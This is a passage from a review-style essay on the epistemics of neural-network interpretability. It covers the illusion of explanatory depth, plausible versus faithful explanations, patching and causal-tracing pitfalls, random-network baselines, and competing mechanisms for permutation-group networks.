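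Trout's target is the feeling of understanding, not understanding itself. When de Regt read him as calling understanding irrelevant or even dangerous, Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that this was a fundamental misinterpretation. He thinks the feeling can also make people reluctant to accept true claims that they don't personally understand. That could easily happen with neural networks, whose real mechanisms may not resemble anything a person would do.

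### Asking people to explain

The year Trout's paper appeared, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments that measured people's sense of understanding directly. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again. Finally, they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

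Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it than before, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Later studies have found it in children and in novice and expert adults. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski argues that scientists are also prone to it and sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

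People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or the plots of films. One likely reason is that people can easily check whether they know a plot by retelling it. A narrative about a mechanism is harder to use as a test, because people can retell it like a plot without understanding the mechanism. Someone who has read that Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin can repeat the account perfectly, so asking them to explain it may not lower their confidence. They would notice the gap in their understanding only if someone asked how the network gets from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

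Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was strongest for devices whose working parts are visible. A person looking at a bicycle can work out what the chain does as they look, and may think they knew it all along. An attribution graph could have a similar effect, because the reader can see all the arrows. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the point to search engines and AI systems, which may make people feel they know whatever they could easily look up. If so, researchers who have a language model write their feature descriptions may feel they understand a circuit that they have never worked through.

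The question "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for an account of the parts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer the first, easier question and think they have answered the second. A researcher who can reliably change a model's answer by turning a feature up knows how to operate the feature, but may not know how the network computes or uses it.

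### Irrelevant detail that satisfies

Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether technical detail can make a bad explanation feel better. They had 81 people with no neuroscience training read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind included a statement about neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning.

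One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The added statement was that the effect happens because of frontal-lobe circuitry that brain scans had linked to self-knowledge.

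On a scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings were:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

People could therefore tell good explanations from bad, but the irrelevant detail removed more than half of the difference. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, reports that students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience class also showed the effect. In later work by Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins, the effect didn't depend on jargon or the length of the explanation. *Idea Technology and Ideology* adds that, according to experts, the neuroscience in that later study made the good explanations worse.

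The effect has held up. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications and found that it was mild on average but varied a great deal between studies. It was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. This fits Trout's view that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, but it also suggests that the feeling doesn't determine everything people conclude.

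The result matters for interpretability because it extends beyond neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found the same preference in several sciences when explanations included references to smaller components or more fundamental processes, even irrelevant ones. Mechanistic explanations of neural networks include such references all the time. "The model refused because refusal features in its middle layers became active" may sound much better than "the model refused because it was in a refusing state", but without further evidence it may explain no more.

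Labels carry a related risk. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that are longer, that list more causes, or that give the phenomenon an empty label. A reader can check for both problems by deleting the labels and the references to layers and features and seeing what is left. The Dallas explanation still claims that the answer depends on an intermediate state rather than a direct association, while nothing is left of the sentence about refusal.

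### Clarity as a signal to stop

None of this would do much harm if people kept investigating after an explanation starts to feel right, but Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that they often don't. People don't have time to get to the bottom of most questions, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. According to Nguyen, they treat confusion as a signal to continue and a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop.

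Trusting the feeling of understanding is usually reasonable, but that trust can be exploited. When people really understand something, they can easily classify new cases, see connections, and produce explanations and pass them on. Someone who wants others to accept a false system can design it to give the same feeling of ease, and can make that feeling stronger than an honest person could, because the system doesn't have to be accurate. A conspiracy theory, for example, lets its believers explain any event and classify any person as friend or enemy. Nguyen worries that such systems make people feel their questions are settled, which differs from Velleman's concern about the emotional resolution that stories provide.

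Nguyen presents the claim about stopping as a supposition. He supports it mainly by arguing that it would unify various findings about echo chambers and the appeal of numerical scores, and he accepts that this makes it only a plausible hypothesis. He also disagrees in part with Trout, who would have scientists judge an explanation by its accuracy and ignore how it feels. Nguyen thinks this may be right for a community that can work on a problem for generations, but not for a person who has to decide something today.

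Nguyen's argument applies even when nobody intends to deceive. He compares some bureaucratic measures to an excellent pastry shop, which is bad for his diet although nobody built it to be. Interpretability could be a similar case. Ameisen and colleagues set the number of active features partly by what looked interpretable in their software, and Lindsey and colleagues published the graphs that they found satisfying. Both choices are reasonable, since an unreadable graph is useless, but they select for clarity, which can improve without any gain in accuracy.

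An invented example shows why this weakens the signal. Suppose a method produces 100 accounts, 30 of them accurate. At first, 80% of the accurate accounts and 20% of the inaccurate ones feel clear. Of these 38 clear accounts, 24 are accurate, so a clear account has a 63% chance of being accurate. The researchers then improve the presentation until 80% of the inaccurate accounts feel clear too. Now 24 accurate and 56 inaccurate accounts feel clear. Readers feel they understand more than before, but a clear account has only a 30% chance of being accurate, the same as any other account.

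### When the feeling can be reliable

Stephen Grimm has objected that Trout's examples don't show that the feeling is unreliable in general. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens, but he was presumably right about many everyday matters, such as why wet wood wouldn't burn. Grimm thinks people are conditionally reliable at spotting what depends on what. They do it well if they have true background beliefs and varied evidence, and use that evidence carefully. A person who believes that the CIA is behind everything suspicious will have the same feeling of insight as anyone else, but will usually be wrong.

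The later *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015) argues that people can't tell by reflection alone whether these conditions hold. They may be able to see that an inference would be reliable *if* their data were representative, but not that the data are representative. Grimm defends the feeling of understanding, but Trout's practical warning still largely applies.

Grimm's examples also suggest why the ability works well in ordinary life. In Alison Gopnik's experiments, children aged two or three worked out which kinds of block made a machine play music. They could watch what happened and sometimes try the blocks themselves. A toddler who pushes a stand to make a toy fall finds out at once whether the push worked. Grimm admits that some of children's causal inferences will be mistaken, but says repetition often reinforces the accurate ones.

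Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) reached a similar conclusion about expert intuition, although Kahneman was known for studying its failures and Klein its successes. They agreed that intuitive judgements deserve trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities through practice and feedback. Even Trout mentions an experiment in which carefully prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, though he denies that it helps his opponents, because scientists don't get such feedback when they explain things.

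Interpretability clearly satisfies the first condition, because a network responds to the same input the same way every time. Researchers can also get feedback faster than in most sciences, because an intervention takes seconds or minutes rather than months. In this respect, Trout's pessimism applies more to a historian or an evolutionary biologist than to someone with access to a network's weights.

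But the feedback is mostly about whether an intervention changed the output, and several different explanations may predict the same change. People trying to improve a model's performance can check their results against a benchmark, and often find out quickly that an idea is bad. There is no comparable score for whether an explanation of the model is correct. Researchers can test their methods on networks built to carry out a known algorithm, but such networks may be unlike the ones that ordinary training produces. Some methods also produce readable explanations when there is nothing to find, so getting an explanation doesn't show that the method worked.

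Ameisen and colleagues found the mistakes in their labels for addition features only because they could plot every sum. No such plot is possible for language features. Because practice without feedback increases confidence more reliably than skill, a researcher could label thousands of these features, become fluent and confident, and never learn which labels were wrong.

Researchers' background beliefs also make the feeling of understanding less reliable. Because researchers know a lot about how people reason, a humanlike account of a network will feel right to them whether or not it is correct.

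Researchers can create some of the missing feedback themselves. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal modelling and preregistration. Formal modelling requires scientists to state their assumptions exactly. In preregistration, they record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data, so they can't revise their predictions in hindsight. If they also recorded how confident they were in each prediction, they could eventually find out how often they are right when they feel sure.

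### What explanations do for the people who read them

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this kind of experiment with language models. They showed people the models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People's judgements improved when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence. The explanations were arguments for an answer rather than accounts of the network's computation, so the study is evidence about how readers respond to explanations, not about whether interpretability works.

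In earlier work, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. In preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, they showed people models that predict apartment prices and let only some of them see how the model calculated its prediction. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. An explanation can therefore improve people's ability to predict a model while weakening their ability to catch its errors.

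People's opinions of an explanation may be unrelated to how well it helps them predict a model's output. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) compared five kinds of explanation for models that classify text or tables of data. They tested whether the explanations helped people predict a model's output on new inputs and after a change to an input. Only a few combinations of explanation, data and test clearly helped. The participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones had helped them.

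Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked directly for the illusion of explanatory depth. They gave people without technical training explanations of individual predictions, showing how much each input had contributed, and left them to work out how the model behaved overall. In a supervised study of 40 people and an online study of 107, participants thought they understood the model less well after being tested on it. Readers of attribution graphs are in a similar position, because each graph covers one prompt but people want to understand the model as a whole.

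Expertise doesn't seem to fully protect people from a false sense of understanding. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Data scientists know far more about models than the public does, but most have never had anyone check how they read these charts.

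The experiments closest to mechanistic interpretability had less discouraging results. They used image-recognition networks, for which researchers can generate synthetic pictures that activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people either these pictures or ordinary photographs that also activated the unit strongly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with the photographs, so the condition with higher confidence also had higher accuracy.

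But the task only required people to recognise what a unit responds to. In a second study, Roland Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two patches covering part of an image would change a unit's activation more. People were right 60% of the time without any pictures to explain the unit, and 68% of the time with the synthetic pictures. Other kinds of picture did about as well. The average gain of eight percentage points is real but small, and someone who found a unit's pictures perfectly clear might have expected to do much better.

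## Faithfulness: convincing explanations that did not describe the network

Interpretability researchers distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, a model trained on human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions will learn to produce the kind of thing people write, but nothing in its training connects that text to the other model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

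*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) compares plausible explanations to the stories people tell after the fact to justify what they did. Such a story may or may not be true, so someone has to check it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires the check to be *independent*, which means it must be able to refute the explanation. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the result need not be pass or fail.

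Several well-known explanations looked fine until someone ran a check of this kind.

### A chip that engineers already understood

Nobody can check an explanation of a language model against a known correct one, and neuroscience has the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tested the methods of neuroscience on something people had designed, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors.

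"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first imitated studies of brain damage on a simulated chip that ran three video games. It forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew each game's first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors and only one game for another 186. Those transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection to any game, though someone interpreting the results as they would a brain study might have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

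By Woodward's standard, the experiment answered a what-if question correctly, since disabling that transistor does stop Donkey Kong. The mistake is to conclude that the transistor is for Donkey Kong. That suggests it wouldn't matter to other programs, and three games are far too few to show that.

Jonas and Kording also recorded how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, which neuroscientists call tuning and often treat as evidence of what a neuron does. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five tuned transistors they plotted was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspect the relationship came from differences between stages of the game.

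Other results were true but not very informative. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals exist and matter, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. Ameisen and colleagues used a similar criterion to decide how many features could be active.

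The study has limits. Jonas and Kording call it a test of the "naïve use" of these methods. They simulated only the start of each game, and a brain differs from a chip in many ways. They say they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly what code the chip was running, or had known to look for an adder. Interpretability researchers have more control over what their networks process, because they can choose any prompt. They can also test their methods on networks with known workings. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the program.

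### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that activated it most. In a collection of questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, so it would have been natural to call it a song neuron.

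When the same model processed passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for neuron 221 described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

To see how common this was, the team showed people sets of ten sentences from four collections, without telling them how they had chosen each set. They counted a pattern only if both people who looked at a set found one:

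| How the team chose the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| They activated a particular neuron most | 80% of 25 |
| They lay furthest along a random direction in the activations | 82% of 33 |
| At random | 14% of 29 |

The last row shows that the annotators weren't just imagining patterns, though one was more generous than the others and reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. The middle row is more worrying because random directions gave readable patterns as often as neurons did, even though a random direction has no reason to correspond to anything the model learned to detect.

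Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the activations. The model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so each has a different group of sentences at the far end. The pattern in each group is real, but it describes those nearby sentences rather than what the neuron responds to in general.

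The samples were small and came from the final layer of one model. The team also found evidence that some directions do have a stable meaning. They tested whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. About 1.6% of the word-neuron pairs showed the same steady trend in all four collections, a small share but far more than chance would produce. Within a single collection, the share was 23 to 30%, so most apparent trends in one collection did not hold in all four.

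They advised researchers to test interpretations on several datasets. Researchers have since moved from studying single neurons towards studying features from sparse autoencoders, and they often inspect texts that activate a feature weakly as well as those that activate it most. These changes help, but the quality of a label still depends on the range of texts used to choose it, as Ameisen and colleagues found with their addition features.

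### A patch that worked by an unintended route

Intervening on the network doesn't always avoid these problems. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a direction in the activations can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It stores three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

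$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is zero for every input, though the output would change if it weren't. All the copying goes through the third number. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch from a run with input 5 along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally. The stored numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the effect we would expect if the direction carried the input, even though the patch didn't change the third number. The patch instead used the difference in the first number between the two runs to make the second number nonzero.

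The same thing can happen in a real model. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, can complete sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to" with the right name, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributed almost nothing.

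Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched both the layer 8 MLP and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference with the patch}}{\text{logit difference without it}}.$$

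At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus what later steps can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The next two rows cast doubt on the direction's apparent success in the MLP. Most of its effect comes from a part that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly *helps* the model get the right answer. Many directions like this can exist because the MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the rest of the network. There was a stronger direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the effect depends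 on something the MLP learned.

The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. Makelov and colleagues also calculated the direction that would most strongly shift the attention of the name-copying heads, without using this search. Its cosine similarity with the residual-stream direction was about 0.78, compared with around 0.03 for random directions. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information at a position has to pass through it, and checking more than the final output.

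### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to both the test and the word "illusion". The group includes the developers of distributed alignment search.

They began with the copying network, where everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. They split that direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, then patched only the first part. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction would also count as an illusion.

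This objection is weaker than it looks, because Wu and colleagues left the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line containing that part, which gives the full 5. But this also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because the network has only one output and both readable parts lie on the same line. So we can't use the example to judge whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the example's division into genuine and misleading directions artificial.

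The objection about measurement is better. Patching the MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance if the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that accounts for half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. At the average logit difference of 3.5, the right name is about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A 46.7% cut would reduce this to roughly 6.5 times, a change that someone looking for partial contributions would want to know about.

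Makelov and colleagues also ran experiments on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which patching did change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed by carrying over the other run's answer and would probably fail on any other pair. That criticism is fair for the experiments on facts but not for those on names, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence templates.

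When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they got nearly the same results, with success rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. So both groups agree that the MLP is the wrong place to look for the name's position. Wu and colleagues regard the odd directions as facts about how the network represents things. The patch certainly has this effect, but whether it misleads people depends on what they conclude from it. They can say that patching this direction shifts the answer, but to say that the model uses the direction to keep track of the names, they also need the evidence in the other rows of the table.

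### Editing a fact where it supposedly isn't stored

Similar reasoning had already caused problems in research on where models store facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. This method, *causal tracing*, pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. They then edited the weights of one of these MLPs to make the model give a new answer. The edit worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

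Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well edits to that layer worked. For replacing one fact with another, the tracing results gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where the fact supposedly wasn't stored. They also tried other kinds of editing, such as erasing a fact. In one of these, tracing was somewhat related to success, but the layer being edited predicted success far better.

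Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit in the place suggested by tracing doesn't show that editing works better where the tracing result is stronger, or that this was the only or best place to make the change. Testing this requires editing the other layers as well, and they knew of no earlier work that focused on it.

Makelov and colleagues later offered a mechanism, showing mathematically that edits of this kind resemble patching along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two had very similar effects. When they removed the part of the direction that isn't passed on to the rest of the network, the effect practically disappeared. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that played no part in recalling the fact. This is a problem for anyone who takes the edit as evidence of where the old answer came from, though not for someone who only wants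 the model to give a new answer.

This work doesn't prove that causal tracing was wrong about where the information is stored. But an edit can change a model's output at a point where the information isn't stored, so a successful edit is now hard to defend as the only evidence for a claim about storage.

### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis common at the time found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of small regions separately, so some were bound to appear active by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no region appeared active.

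*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Running a method on such a network is a *baseline test*. If the method still produces a good-looking explanation, getting one from a trained network is weak evidence that it describes anything the network learned.

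Having many features to search makes this worse. Suppose someone looks for a "dishonesty feature" by comparing ten dishonest prompts with ten honest ones, and picks any feature whose value is higher on every dishonest prompt than on every honest one. A feature with random values would pass this test once in 184,756 times. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, so if all their values were random, about 160 would pass by luck. Real features aren't independent random numbers, so the true figure could be quite different. Testing on new prompts would rule out most of the lucky ones.

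Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a baseline test of this kind as early as 2018, on methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. When they randomised the network's weights, some of these methods still gave much the same picture. Researchers often cite this result, but they haven't always applied the same test to newer methods.

Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models of various sizes, and on those of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe the features and scored the descriptions. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

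Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it, and even a random network tends to produce similar activations each time it is given the same word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Texas" in a network that has learned nothing about Texas. The description "active on the word Texas" would be accurate, but it would be wrong to say that the network had learned the concept. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include random networks for comparison and measure how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word is much less interesting than one for an idea that people can express in many ways.

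*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different baseline, in which the network is trained but part of the autoencoder is random. An autoencoder's decoder contains one direction for each feature, and the autoencoder is supposed to discover these directions through training. In one version of the test, the directions are random and frozen. In another, training can change them only slightly. The researchers replaced the network's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. The autoencoders with slightly changed directions did about as well as fully trained autoencoders of the common ReLU type, and sometimes better. The frozen ones did modestly worse. When the researchers used five features at a time to detect a concept, the frozen versions trailed by only 3 to 8%.

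Features found by training a sparse autoencoder can also be compared with the network's own MLP neurons, which need no extra training. Each neuron has a "key", the input pattern it responds to, and a "value", what it adds to the output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as the autoencoder's features.

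Defenders of sparse autoencoders have some good replies. If trained and random networks get the same score, the problem may be the score rather than the autoencoder. A score that fails to distinguish the two networks doesn't show that their features are equally good. ReLU autoencoders are also an early type, so they are easier to match than the best ones available. Most importantly, the evidence goes beyond readable features. The "Sacramento" result couldn't have come from a random network, because a random network wouldn't have answered "Austin" to begin with.

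These replies are stronger for the Dallas account than for autoencoders in general, because nobody has intervened on most of the millions of autoencoder features. For those features, the only evidence is often a readable description and a good reconstruction, and both can occur without the kind of discovery that people take them to show. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the evidence can identify a single explanation, since several may fit the same network.

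### Descriptions written by language models

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions. The usual way of scoring them comes from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 some passages along with the neuron's activation on each word, and it wrote a short description. Then they gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and asked it to guess the activation on each word. The score is essentially the correlation between the guesses $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

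$$\text{score} = \text{corr}(s_i, a_i).$$

In a version that needs less compute, a model picks out the passages on which the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used scores of this kind to argue that autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons and other directions in the same network.

These scores measure more than plausibility, because a well-written description will score badly if it doesn't match the activations. But they measure only whether someone could guess the feature's activity from the description, and the result depends on which passages the test includes.

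The feature that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "Texas" is active on text about Texan law and government. Suppose a scoring model uses that label to predict whether the feature is active on each of ten passages, five on which it is active and five chosen at random from the internet. The random passages probably don't mention Texas, so the label would get a perfect score even though it is too broad. Adding five passages about Texan barbecue would lower the score, because the model would wrongly predict that the feature is active on them. Someone who saw only the first score would not know that the label leaves out law and government.

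A high score also doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output. Wu and colleagues report that Jing Huang and colleagues examined the neuron descriptions from GPT-4 and found that a neuron's activity could correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that use the concept. The human descriptions in *ADAG* had a milder version of this problem, since they predicted what activates a group better than what it promotes.

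So a description needs two scores, one for how well it predicts what activates the feature and one for how well it predicts what changes when someone alters the feature. Heap and colleagues' result suggests also computing the first score on a random network. If the score is the same there, the description may still be accurate, but it isn't evidence of learning.

### The same sentence, true and false

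It took a further experiment to reveal each of these mistakes. A reader might have seen a short, clear claim in each case, and careful reading would not have shown what was wrong with it.

| The claim | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|
| This transistor is for Donkey Kong | Run many other programs, or control the code |
| This neuron detects questions about songs | Read its top sentences in other collections |
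| This direction in the MLP tracks the order of the names | Remove the part that later steps can't read, and patch the whole MLP |
| This layer stores the fact, because editing it works | Edit other layers |
| The network has learned this feature | Run the method on a network with random weights |
| This feature makes the model talk about Texas | Change the feature and look at the output |

None of these tests would have caught all the mistakes. Testing on other collections of text would not reveal the dormant route in the MLP, and a comparison with random weights would not expose the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor. A researcher has to think about how a particular claim could be wrong before choosing a test.

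The experiment on names shows most clearly why an explanation's wording can't establish whether it is faithful. The sentence "In layer 8, GPT-2 tracks the order of the names along a single direction" is well supported when it refers to the direction in the residual stream. Someone who had found only the direction in the MLP could have written the same sentence and supported it with a successful patch, but they would have been describing a route that the model doesn't normally use.

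## Uniqueness: several explanations that fit the same network

Even if an explanation passes every test that researchers can think of, a different explanation might pass the same tests. This happened in 2023, when two teams studied the same kind of small network on the same task and published mechanisms that can't both be right.

### The task, with six permutations

The networks learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging items. For example, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, let $x$ swap 1 and 2, and let $y$ swap 2 and 3. The product $xy$ means applying $y$ first and then $x$. Since $y$ leaves 1 in place and $x$ then sends it to 2, $xy$ sends 1 to 2. It also sends 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The order matters, since $yx$ sends 1 to 3.

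The six permutations of three items form a *group*, called $S_3$. A group is a set with an associative rule that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member $x$ has an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes it. Both teams concentrated on $S_5$, the group of 120 permutations of five items, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs.

The network receives $x$ and $y$ and gives every possible answer $z$ a score:

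$$f(z \mid x, y) = b(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,].$$

Neuron $i$ has one stored value for $x$ and another for $y$. It adds them, and ReLU sets the sum to zero if it is negative. The output weights $u_i(z)$ determine how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each answer, and $b(z)$ is a fixed bias.

### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks using representation theory, which studies groups as sets of matrices. For $S_3$, we can place the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each swap is then a reflection, the identity leaves the triangle in place, and the other two permutations are 120° rotations, one in each direction. Each permutation $x$ therefore has a 2×2 matrix $\rho(x)$. Making one movement after another corresponds to multiplying their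 matrices, so $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. Matrices that satisfy this equation form a *representation* of the group.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here it is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation. A network could therefore score each answer by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big) = \text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1}),$$

which is 2 when $z = xy$ and lower for every other answer. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks store the matrices for $x$ and $y$, multiply them using the neurons, and compute the trace with the output weights.

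Their main $S_5$ network relied on two representations. The *sign* representation gives 1 or −1 depending on whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The *standard* representation uses 4×4 matrices that permute the five corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. The traces in these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the test loss by 70%, so the part of the scores it left out seemed to be noise.

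They found similar support inside the network. The two representations explained almost all the variance in the stored values for $x$ and $y$. When they removed the component of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the standard $\rho(xy)$, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the components for $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ made no difference. But $\rho(xy)$ accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in those neurons, and they didn't fully explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

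### Comparing cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the two permutations in $S_3$ that leave 1 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a *coset*. In this example, the two permutations that send 1 to 2 form one coset, and the two that send 1 to 3 form another.

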